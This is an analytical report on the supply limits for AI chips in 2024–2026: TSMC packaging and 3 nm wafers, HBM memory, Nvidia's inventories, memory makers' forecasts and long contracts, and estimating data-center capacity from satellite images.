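Packaging was the component in shortest supply around the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity faster than the designers could use it, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

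By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM use rose from 64% to 68% in each quarter of 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the market only doubled. This was partly because Nvidia's newer chips carry more memory. A B300 has 3.6 times as much as an H100. US export controls also took most Chinese buyers out of the market from December 2024, which freed supply for American designers.

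These percentages show how much of the supply the four designers used, not how scarce it was. HBM makers could have sold out in 2024 even though the four designers took only two-thirds of their output, because Chinese companies were buying much of the rest. The designers used 84% of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025, but the other 16% wasn't necessarily idle, since other companies also package chips there. Industry reports from mid-2025 also described stocks building up for the simpler version of CoWoS while supply of the version for Blackwell stayed tight.

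Most logic wafers go into phones, PCs and other products, so when AI companies use 10% of the supply, they can get more by outbidding other customers. Once they use nearly all of the HBM or CoWoS supply, there are few other customers to outbid, and they have to wait for new factories.

The HBM share also depends on the assumed price. Epoch AI counts memory in gigabytes and converts it to dollars to compare it with the market. If actual prices in 2025 were 10% higher than it assumed, the four designers used 99% of the market instead of 90%. In about 5% of its simulations, their estimated demand exceeds the entire 2025 HBM supply, which can't be right but shows how close the two numbers are.

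The growing weight of memory also shows up in costs. Spending on parts for the four designers' chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates the following shares:

| Part | First quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% (42–62%) | 63% (54–73%) |
| CoWoS packaging | 19% (12–27%) | 15% (9–22%) |
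| Logic dies | 14% (10–20%) | 13% (9–19%) |
| Circuit board, power delivery and other parts | 15% (11–21%) | 10% (7–12%) |

The ranges in brackets are calculated with one part's cost at one extreme and all the others at the opposite extreme. HBM's share probably changed between the two dates, even though its ranges overlap. It could have stayed flat only if the two estimates were wrong in opposite directions, which is unlikely because Epoch AI used the same method for both.

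### Chips that nobody had bought yet

Sales figures exclude unsold chips, which have already used wafers, packaging and memory. Epoch AI uses balance sheets to add them back. In late January 2026, Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory, of which GPUs probably made up 70% to 80%.

| Category | Nvidia's balance | What Epoch AI assumes about the GPU share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | About half is HBM (range 30–70%) |
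| Work in process | $8.8 billion | All have used logic wafers; about 70% have also used HBM and packaging |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | All have used every part |

Companies record inventory at production cost, so Epoch AI estimates chip counts by dividing inventory balances by the bill of materials (the summed cost of the parts in one chip). It estimates that the parts in an H200 cost $3,480. The roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025 would appear in its accounts as $2.4 billion. Dividing that by a selling price of $26,000 would give only 94,000 chips.

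Those 700,000 H200s hold almost 100 million GB of memory. Epoch AI spreads their production over 2025, with 45% in the third quarter. It reasons that Nvidia wouldn't hold finished chips for long, but that Blackwell had displaced most H200 production by the end of the year. Little direct evidence supports this timing.

Assumptions about raw materials can shift a single quarter's result. If GPUs make up 75% of Nvidia's inventory and half of their raw materials are HBM, the HBM stockpile is worth $1.4 billion. Epoch AI assigns 70% of it, or $1 billion, to the last quarter of 2025, which is 9% of that quarter's HBM market. If HBM made up 30% or 70% of raw materials, that share would be 5% or 12%. The estimate of 97% HBM use in that quarter is therefore less certain than it looks. It may also be slightly too high, because Nvidia's financial year ended almost four weeks into 2026, so some of the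 inventory belongs to January.

Write-downs help to count chips that export rules left without buyers. In April 2025 the US restricted sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of them. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of what an H20's parts cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports of how many chips the rule affected. This match is one of the better tests of Epoch AI's cost estimates. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X chips, then reversed $360 million of that when it got licenses to sell some of them. Epoch AI counts the whole batch as produced around the start of 2025 and removes the later sales to avoid counting the same chips twice.

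Google's and Amazon's component use is harder to estimate because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. Epoch AI estimates what the two companies used in late 2025 by projecting how many chips they would receive in early 2026. For Google, it used Broadcom's AI revenue forecast to project 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. It thinks leaving out the two companies' stocks of parts understates their use, especially of HBM.

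### The missing memory of late 2024

The row labeled "Other" covers whatever the four designers didn't use. It includes use by other chip designers, idle capacity, suppliers' stocks, and Epoch AI's errors.

In the last quarter of 2024, this row accounted for about $2.65 billion of HBM, more than a third of the market. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December. If each held 16 GB at $12 to $15 per GB, they were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, between half and two-thirds of the unexplained amount. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four such stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 1.75 million chips.

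In the next quarter, with the controls in force, the unexplained amount fell to $940 million, or 15% of the market.

The dollar value of "Other" HBM was unusual in late 2024, although its share of the market was about a third, as it had been all year. This unexplained HBM was worth roughly $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion in the third quarter, grew by about $1 billion over the next three months, and then fell by almost $2 billion. An analyst who had only these numbers might have blamed an error in the fourth-quarter market estimate. Reports of Chinese buying provide an explanation for the residual, and the size of the residual suggests that the reported scale of that buying was plausible.

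### How independent are the checks?

Epoch AI's figures agree well with most outside estimates:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research); 96,000 (JP Morgan, for all of Broadcom) |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2025 | 1.28 million | 1.19 million (SemiAnalysis) |
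| Nvidia's share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| Combined share of AMD, Google and Amazon | 21% | 27% (TrendForce) |

The last two rows matter most for the memory ceiling. The estimates for Nvidia are almost identical, but TrendForce's shares leave 5% of HBM for everyone else, while Epoch AI's leave 10%.

Some of this agreement comes from shared sources. The industry site SemiWiki supplied several of the year-end CoWoS figures in Epoch AI's model, and TrendForce supplied one. Epoch AI also cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares as a check. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so an outsider can't tell whether its analysts talked to the same suppliers. IFP draws on Epoch AI's database for its estimate of H200 sales and takes its figure for AI's use of 3 nm wafers from SemiAnalysis.

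News reports make the problem worse because several articles may repeat a single piece of evidence. In June 2026, TrendForce published an estimate of CoWoS capacity from Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, which cited unnamed investors. TrendForce's news service works separately from its research team, but a reader could easily mistake such a number for TrendForce's own estimate. In a longer chain, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited TrendForce, which cited supply-chain sources and local media.

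Forecasts can agree and still be inaccurate, as those for TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 show. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a newspaper forecast of 90,000 wafers a month. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast 88,000. These differed by only 2%, but the June 2026 estimate for the year was 120,000 to 140,000. Forecasts for the end of 2025 differed more. In autumn 2024, SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS monthly capacity to reach 65,000 wafers next year* (2024) relayed a DIGITIMES forecast of 65,000, while TechPowerUp relayed one of 80,000 from the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ. Epoch AI's later range of 65,000 to 75,000 includes the lower forecast but not the higher one.

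The most useful checks on the supply estimates use different evidence from the estimates themselves. TSMC's revenue and Nvidia's write-down come from company accounts, so they do not depend on analysts' views of packaging lines. CoWoS capacity has no comparable check, which makes its estimate the weakest of the three.

### What limits production in 2026

Wafers, packaging and memory were all short in 2026, and analysts disagreed about how to rank the shortages. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) named 3 nm wafers as the main limit, followed by memory, and described CoWoS packaging as tight but easing. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving to 3 nm at the same time. The paper estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, counting network chips and the ordinary processors in AI servers as well as AI chips. At that share, AI companies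 can no longer count on getting all the wafers they want by outbidding phone makers.

AI chip designers could still get some of the wafers meant for smartphones. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers planned for 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 Rubins (roughly six per wafer) or 1.5 million TPU v7s (roughly 14 per wafer). Six per wafer seems low for Rubin, even with its two large dies, and the calculation may include the other 3 nm parts in a Rubin rack. Even so, a wafer of Rubins provides about 56 H100e and a wafer of TPUs about 32, so the computing power from a fixed number of wafers depends on which chips they are used to make.

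TSMC's later accounts show how the wafer estimate can go wrong in a shortage. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported revenue of $46.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with 3 nm at 33% of wafer revenue. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue as a year earlier, 3 nm brought in about $13.5 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that would be 225,000 wafers a month. But *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) had put output at no more than 175,000 a month in June. TSMC may have raised output over the summer. If it didn't, the average price was nearer $26,000, and using the old price would overstate supply by almost 30%.

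TSMC's packaging capacity of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month is about twice its level at the end of 2025, and the June report projected that other packaging companies would add 50,000 to 60,000. The report estimated the shortfall at 20% of demand, falling to 10% by the end of the year. According to IFP, Nvidia alone had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than double what it used in 2025.

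But the shortage persisted. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, packaging and TSMC's two newest processes were still in short supply, according to Chen (2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). By late October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by 20%.

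TrendForce expected the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to more expensive types (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). It also expected the shortage to last through that year. All three HBM makers had sold all of their 2026 production in advance.

We can't rank the three parts by scarcity from prices alone, because TSMC often rations wafers among its customers when it could charge more. Chip designers' plans are better evidence. According to 박, designers are considering the change reported for Rubin Ultra, from stacks of 12 DRAM layers to stacks of eight, so that they can build more chips from the same supply of memory. If wafers or packaging were the only limit, using less memory per chip would cut costs but wouldn't produce more chips, so the plan makes sense as a way to raise output only if memory is limiting production.

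HBM therefore looks like the tightest part at the end of 2026, with 3 nm wafers close behind and packaging third. Memory and wafers are close enough that easing one shortage would quickly make the other the main limit. In October, Wei said that TSMC's shortfall was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink. TSMC's additional 3 nm factories will start production only in 2027 and 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

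The answer can also differ between companies. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that Nvidia had reserved wafers, packaging, HBM and circuit boards early, while Google secured some components late and had to limit its growth. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* listed optical parts and circuit boards among Broadcom's shortages. Epoch AI's model covers neither optical parts nor the supply of circuit boards, so it can overestimate how many chips a company could finish.

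A shortage of HBM limits total memory more firmly than total computing power. For example, 2.88 billion GB is enough for 10 million chips with 288 GB each or 15 million with 192 GB. The second option allows 50% more computing power if TSMC can supply 50% more logic dies and packages. However, TrendForce expects the smaller, eight-layer stacks to cost 10% to 20% more per GB. Each stack also needs a base die under the DRAM, and a smaller stack spreads the cost of that die over fewer gigabytes.

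## Memory makers' statements and market forecasts

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, so their factories limit how much memory AI chips can have. The companies discuss their plans with investors every quarter. During 2026, all three said the memory shortage would get worse in 2027, while some outside analysts expected it to ease.

### How memory supply grows

A memory maker can produce more bits by building factories or by switching to a denser process, which fits more bits on each wafer. To make more HBM, it can also move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

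In July 2026 Samsung said that a new factory takes more than three years to start producing, as 董 (2026) reported in *三星电话会*. In October it said that higher spending across the industry in 2027 was unlikely to raise output in 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*.

Most of the factories that can add memory supply before 2029 are therefore already under construction. Micron gave the dates for its factories on its September call, which 鲍 (2026) transcribed in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. SK Hynix described its plans on its October call, which 董 (2026) transcribed in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*.

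| Site | Company | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, South Korea (HBM4) | SK Hynix | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| Singapore (HBM packaging) | Micron | First output in early 2027 |
| First Idaho factory | Micron | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron | Significant shipments from mid-2027 |
| First Yongin factory, South Korea | SK Hynix | Start-up spending in 2027 |
| Second Idaho factory | Micron | First wafers in late 2028 |
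| Japan (expansion, for denser processes) | Micron | First output in late 2028 |
| First New York factory | Micron | First wafers in 2030 |

Micron said that a new factory usually takes several quarters after its first wafers to add much to supply. The first Idaho factory will therefore matter more for supply in 2028 than in 2027.

Denser processes increase supply sooner than new factories do, but each step adds fewer bits than it used to. Micron listed these smaller gains among the limits on supply on its June 2026 call, according to a summary on moomoo, along with construction times, permits and a shortage of skilled workers. SK Hynix told investors in October that more factories would not bring a matching rise in supply.

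HBM makes this worse because it uses more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM. Each HBM die needs room for vertical connections to the dies above and below it, and one bad die can ruin a whole stack. By a common rule of thumb, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in servers and PCs.

Suppose a company has 100 wafers, and each can hold one unit of ordinary DRAM or a third of a unit of HBM. If it uses 20 wafers for HBM, it makes 80 units of DRAM and 6.7 of HBM. Moving ten more wafers to HBM changes this to 70 units of DRAM and 10 of HBM, so HBM output rises by 50% and total output falls by 8%. But if the next generation of HBM needs four times the area of ordinary DRAM instead of three times, those 30 wafers make only 7.5 units of HBM, 12.5% more than the original 20 did. Samsung expects a change in this direction, since the dies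 for HBM4E and HBM5, the next two generations, are larger and need more layers of metal wiring.

### Why a company might choose ordinary DRAM

The usual incentive to make HBM weakened in 2026. In October 2025, buyers with contracts paid $8.70 for a DDR5 chip of 16 gigabits, and by September 2026 the contract price had reached $48 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Such a chip holds 2 GB, so the price per gigabyte rose from about $4 to $24. TrendForce's average HBM price for 2026 was about $13 per gigabyte.

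A wafer of DDR5 holds three times as many gigabytes as a wafer of HBM, and at the September price it would bring in more than five times as much. Even at the $30 per gigabyte that TrendForce forecasts for HBM in 2027, DDR5 would bring in 2.4 times as much. The real gap is probably smaller, because large customers with long contracts may pay less than $48, but it helps explain why HBM prices had to rise. Micron and SK Hynix both said their 2027 HBM prices would narrow the difference in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

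This makes HBM volume partly a commercial decision. If demand for phones and PCs collapsed, memory makers could move wafers to HBM well before they could finish a new factory. If ordinary DRAM stayed this profitable, they might make less HBM than their factories allow.

### The conflicting outlooks of 2026

| Who | When | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | July and October | Worst year | Shortage | Shortage through 2030 |
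| Samsung | July and October | Worse than 2026 | Shortage | |
| Micron | September | Tighter than 2026 | Tighter than 2026 | No date for a return to balance |
| Team Group | November | Worst until mid-year | Balance in the second half at the earliest | |
| DIGITIMES | July | | Possible glut | |
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows significantly | Market still growing | Possible pullback in 2029 |

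The longest forecast came from SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung. On the day the company listed on Nasdaq, he predicted that the memory shortage would be worst in 2027 and last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). He had an obvious reason to be optimistic about prices that day, but the company repeated the forecast in October (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

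A year earlier, SK Hynix had expected HBM supply to stay tight "even in 2027," according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Its estimate of when supply would loosen had since moved by about three years, so the 2030 date could easily move too.

All three memory makers gain when customers believe in a long shortage, because worried customers sign contracts sooner and at higher prices. But the makers also know more than anyone else about supply, including when their machines arrive and how many good dies each wafer yields, so their statements about output in 2027 and 2028 deserve considerable weight.

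Memory makers know much less about demand, and some of what they say about it is second-hand. SK Hynix's October forecast that large cloud companies would raise capital expenditure by more than 60% in 2027 came from market research firms. Samsung also based its October statement about 2028 on the views of several research firms. An analyst who treats Samsung and those firms as separate sources would count some of the same evidence twice.

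Micron was more cautious about when the shortage would end. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company had no "line of sight" to when supply and demand would balance, as Morales (2026) reported in *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than a prediction that the shortage will last through 2030.

Team Group, a Taiwanese company, buys memory chips and sells finished modules. Its chief executive, Gerry Chen, said he had to pay 30% to 50% above contract prices to get enough chips. But Team Group isn't a neutral source either, because it also profits when the chips it holds gain value. Its gross margin rose to 49.3% in the third quarter.

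The pessimistic forecasts come from people who have less to gain from high memory prices, but also less access to order books. Wang's (2026) DIGITIMES article, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, covered investors' fear that record data-center spending would end in oversupply. It appeared when a rally in memory stocks had stalled. Share prices are a poor guide to that risk, though. SK Hynix's shares rose 11% on its record results in October, and Samsung's fell on its own record results a day later, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026).

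Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, contradicts the memory makers more directly. It expects the gap to narrow in 2027 as DRAM capacity grows and demand shifts, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. Given the factory dates, the three big makers are unlikely to increase supply by much that soon. However, high prices could narrow the gap by reducing demand. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026, which would free some DRAM.

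The pullback that Sigmaintell considers possible in 2029 fits the factory dates better. If factories take a little over three years to start producing, those that companies decided to build during the 2026 price surge will do so in 2029 or 2030. Fortune (2026) describes a cycle in which high prices lead to too much investment, the new supply pushes prices down, and manufacturers cut back until the next shortage. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor, expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and has warned that memory booms have always ended when such supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also identifies overcapacity as a risk.

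The disagreement about 2029 is mostly about demand. Suppose that demand in 2026 is 30% above supply, and that supply grows by 25% a year in 2027 and 2028 and by 35% in 2029, when more factories open. If demand grows by 30% a year, demand will be 35% above supply in 2029. If demand grows by 15% a year, supply will be 7% above demand. Both growth rates are plausible for a market that depends on a few companies' AI budgets, so nobody can rule out either a shortage or a glut in 2029.

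### What long contracts reveal

Memory makers say the cycle will be different this time because customers have signed long contracts. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large cloud companies that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements usually last five years and include deposits and agreed price ranges. Samsung has signed ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. It aims to put 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity under binding multi-year contracts, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*.

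Micron has disclosed the most detail. Its 26 contracts require customers to pay for the agreed volume whether or not they take it, and Micron expects the contracts to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Customers have remaining obligations of about $150 billion and have backed the contracts with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits.

Deposits are much better evidence of demand than a survey or a sales forecast, because a buyer who expected a glut in 2028 would not want to pay now for chips to be delivered in 2029. The contracts also make it likely that the makers will sell the volumes they plan for the next two years.

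However, the contracts guarantee less revenue than the headlines suggest. Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for its next quarter. If revenue stayed at that level through the end of 2030, 35% of it would be about $370 billion, but the remaining obligations are only $150 billion. This is probably because many contracts have minimum prices well below today's, and about a quarter of the contract revenue has no fixed price range. If so, prices could fall a long way without any customer breaking a contract.

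Contracts also don't show total demand for memory. SK Hynix said that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, but in a shortage buyers often ask several suppliers for the same chips. If a cloud company needs 100 units and asks each of the three makers for 60, the requests total 180. Nobody outside the companies can measure how often this happens, and some of those requests would disappear as soon as supply improved.

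Memory described as "sold out" isn't necessarily under contract. SK Hynix described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but that included volumes still under negotiation. Team Group had contracts and still couldn't get the full volume. Most of the contracts cover memory in general, so a contract for half of a company's capacity can't be used to work out how much of it will be HBM.

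Contracts may even bring the next glut sooner. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, with most of the increase going to new buildings. It said the contracts gave it the confidence to do so. If Samsung and SK Hynix reason the same way, all three could be adding capacity to meet the same expected demand.

### Revenue, wafers, bits and bandwidth

The record revenues of 2026 say little about how much memory the companies shipped. Revenue growth has two parts:

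growth in revenue = growth in bits × growth in average price per bit

If revenue doubles while the number of bits shipped grows by 25%, the average price per bit has risen by 60%, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. Analysts can divide the revenue growth between bits and price by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. Here ln 1.25 ÷ ln 2 is 0.32, so bits account for about a third of the growth and price for about two-thirds.

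The real figures are more extreme. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won for July to September 2026, up from 24.45 trillion won in the same quarter of 2025 (TrendForce, *SK hynix Posts Record 3Q Profit*, 2025). Micron's revenue for its 2026 financial year was $133.2 billion, 3.5 times the previous year's. Both yearly comparisons in the table use an assumed bit growth of 25%, in line with Micron's estimate for industry-wide DRAM shipments in 2026. For the quarterly comparison, SK hynix reported that its DRAM bits rose by about 10% and its DRAM price by a percentage in the high 20s (28% in the table).

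| Comparison | Revenue | Bits | Price per bit | Share of growth from bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.0× | 1.25× | 1.6× | 32% |
| SK Hynix DRAM, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.4× | 1.10× | 1.28× | 28% |
| Micron, financial year 2025 to 2026 | 3.5× | 1.25× | 2.8× | 18% |
| SK Hynix, third quarter of 2025 to 2026 | 4.3× | 1.25× | 3.4× | 15% |

The 25% is an approximation for one company, but changing it has little effect on the conclusion. If SK Hynix had shipped 40% more bits, its average price would still have tripled.

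The average price can change even when no product's price does, because it also depends on the mix of products shipped. In late 2025, HBM cost several times as much per gigabyte as DDR5, so shipping a larger share of HBM raised the average. At September 2026 prices, the same shift would have lowered it.

Revenue can also be close to forecast when shipment volume is not. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix shipped 7.4% less HBM than analysts had forecast on average, at prices 6.1% higher than their average forecast, according to S&P Global (2026). Multiplying 0.926 by 1.061 gives 0.98, so HBM revenue was only about 2% below what the two forecasts together implied.

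The same problem affects forecasts of the HBM market in dollars. In December 2025 Micron forecast that the market would grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, reaching that size two years earlier than it had expected, as transcribed in Statementdog's *美光科技 (MU) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. $100 billion would buy about 7.5 billion GB at TrendForce's 2026 price, but 3.4 billion GB at its 2027 price. If the average price in 2025 was $15 per GB, the first volume would be about three times the 2025 volume and the second less than 50% above it.

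Wafer counts are closer to physical output, but they too can grow at a different rate from bits. If a new process puts 10% more bits on each wafer, a company needs only 14% more wafers to make 25% more bits. If it also moves wafers to HBM, its total bits may not grow at all.

Bandwidth can grow much faster than any of these. Nvidia's B300 and Rubin both have 288 GB in eight stacks, but each HBM3E stack on the B300 delivers 1 TB/s and each HBM4 stack on Rubin delivers 2.4 TB/s. If the industry made 25% more HBM bits and switched entirely from the B300's stacks to Rubin's, total HBM bandwidth would triple.

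SK Hynix expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the last quarter of 2026. HBM4 already made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

Shorter stacks would increase bandwidth further. SK Hynix confirmed that some customers want to move from 12 layers to eight. The same number of bits would then fill 50% more stacks, each with its own connections. In the example above, total bandwidth would grow 4.5-fold instead of threefold if package makers could handle the extra stacks.

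SK Hynix also said that larger dies would make up for much of the lost capacity per stack. For example, eight layers of 4 GB hold 32 GB, only 11% less than 12 layers of 3 GB. A forecast of HBM bits therefore predicts bandwidth poorly unless it also specifies the type and height of the stacks.

### How memory forecasts have done

Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies compared old forecasts with later results in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (2026). In late 2023, a public forecast put memory revenue for 2024 at about $130 billion. Actual revenue was $165 billion, 27% higher. A 2024 forecast put combined revenue from DRAM and NAND (storage memory) at about $206 billion for 2025 and $214 billion for both 2026 and 2027, on the assumption that growth would level off once prices returned to normal.

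Creative Strategies now estimates $230 billion to $240 billion for 2025, with a midpoint 14% above that forecast. Its July 2026 model forecasts $550 billion to $570 billion for 2026 and $800 billion to $850 billion for 2027. As Bajarin points out, only actual sales, not a newer forecast, can prove an older forecast wrong.

In roughly three months of 2026, Samsung's memory business, SK Hynix and Micron together took in about $239 billion, more than the 2024 forecast for the whole industry's sales that year. At the exchange rate in Nam's report, Samsung's memory revenue in the third quarter was about $106 billion and SK Hynix's revenue was about $79 billion. Micron's revenue was $54 billion in a quarter that ended in early September.

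The July 2026 model's forecast for that year also looks too low, and was probably out of date within four months. Another quarter at the same level would bring the second half of 2026 to $478 billion, leaving at most $92 billion of the forecast for the first half. But Micron and SK Hynix alone took in close to $100 billion in their second-quarter reporting periods, judging by the growth rates they later reported.

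Before the boom, forecasts had been too high. In mid-2022 World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, the industry's statistics body, forecast that total chip sales would grow to about $680 billion in 2023, but they fell to about $527 billion. Memory had one of the steepest drops, from about $154 billion in 2021 to about $92 billion in 2023. The $130 billion forecast for memory in 2024 therefore already implied a strong recovery, and the actual recovery was almost twice as large.

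The turn was hard to see in revenue. In the third quarter of 2021, SK Hynix shipped slightly fewer DRAM bits than in the previous quarter, and fewer than it had planned, but its average price rose by nearly 10%, according to Jeong, in *[Concall] SK Hynix "3Q DRAM Shipments Below Previous Plan*. DRAM revenue would still have grown by 6% or 7%.

Past price data would not have helped anyone anticipate 2026 prices either. The DDR5 price in Herbst's report rose 5.5-fold in 11 months. That departs from the usual yearly decline in Farmer and Lafond's DRAM data by 5 to 6 times the typical amount. One chip's contract price is more volatile than a long series of averages, but such a year would have been practically impossible under their model.

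Forecasts of bit growth seem to have been more accurate. In October 2025 SK Hynix expected DRAM demand to grow by more than 20% in 2026, according to Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. A year later the company put 2026 growth in the mid-20s percent, as did Micron. Bits are easier to forecast during a shortage because makers sell everything they produce, and production depends on factories that already exist.

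But one good forecast doesn't establish a track record, and outside analysts don't all agree even about the current year. 鉅亨網 reported a forecast that total memory bits would grow by only 8% in 2026, while Micron expected growth of 20% or more for both DRAM and NAND. The two forecasts may be based on different ways of counting bits, but projections that used them would start 2027 with memory supplies about 15% apart.

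### How far ahead HBM volume can be projected

No company publishes a forecast of HBM bits for the whole industry, so a projection has to combine the parts above:

HBM bits = DRAM capacity × HBM's share of wafers ÷ wafer area per bit of HBM

DRAM capacity here means the bits the industry could make if every wafer held ordinary DRAM, and wafer area is relative to ordinary DRAM. All figures in the table are multiples of their 2026 values. The first three rows are judgments based on memory makers' statements, and the last row combines them, assuming their errors are independent.

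| | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM capacity | 1.22–1.28 | 1.44–1.69 | 1.7–3.3 |
| HBM's share of wafers | 1.0–1.25 | 1.0–1.5 | 0.8–2.0 |
| Effect of HBM's larger dies | 0.9–1.0 | 0.75–1.0 | 0.6–1.0 |
| HBM bits | 1.3 (1.2–1.5) | 1.7 (1.3–2.1) | 2.4 (1.3–4.4) |

The 2027 forecast is the firmest. SK Hynix again expects DRAM growth in the mid-20s percent, Samsung has sold all of its 2027 HBM, and Micron has agreements for most of its own. The main uncertainty is whether the makers will deliver what they have sold. They may not, given the 7.4% shortfall that S&P Global gives for a single quarter.

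For 2028, the factory dates still limit total DRAM, but the makers have more time to change HBM's share, which adds more to the uncertainty than the factories do. A large rise in HBM prices relative to DDR5 would make the upper half of the range more likely, while dies that grow as much as Samsung suggests would make the lower half more likely.

By 2030, memory makers could be running factories they have only begun to plan, or could have canceled them after a fall in prices. The top of the range is more than three times the bottom, and a deep downturn could push HBM output below the range. Public statements can therefore support a projection of HBM volume only about two years ahead. For 2029 and 2030, separate scenarios for a continued shortage and a glut are better than a single growth rate.

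These ranges cover only growth, so converting them to gigabytes requires a starting volume. The uncertain price of HBM was enough to make the 2025 estimate vary by a factor of two. If the starting volume for 2026 is equally uncertain, the highest plausible figure in gigabytes is about 2.1 times the lowest for 2027, 2.4 times for 2028 and 4 times for 2030. A reliable count of the HBM that the three companies ship today would therefore improve the projection for the next two years more than a better growth forecast would.

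## Buildings, clusters and customs records

The evidence so far comes mostly from companies that sell chips or memory. But chips also need buildings with a lot of power and cooling, and most chips cross several borders before they get there. Satellite images, local permits and customs records show these buildings and shipments even when chip companies publish nothing.

### Sizing a data center from outside

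Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its designers planned for. Analysts count and measure the cooling towers and fans in satellite images. Permits for backup generators can give a second estimate. The next step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

IT power is what the computing equipment draws, without the cooling. Power per chip includes a share of the server and network around it.

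Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one campus in Inner Mongolia, China, building by building. Huawei started clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Epoch AI leaves out the northern zone because the buildings there don't have enough cooling for AI chips.

| Date | Evidence | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| March 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
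| May 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (projected) | Official filing that Building 2 is complete, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 under construction | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

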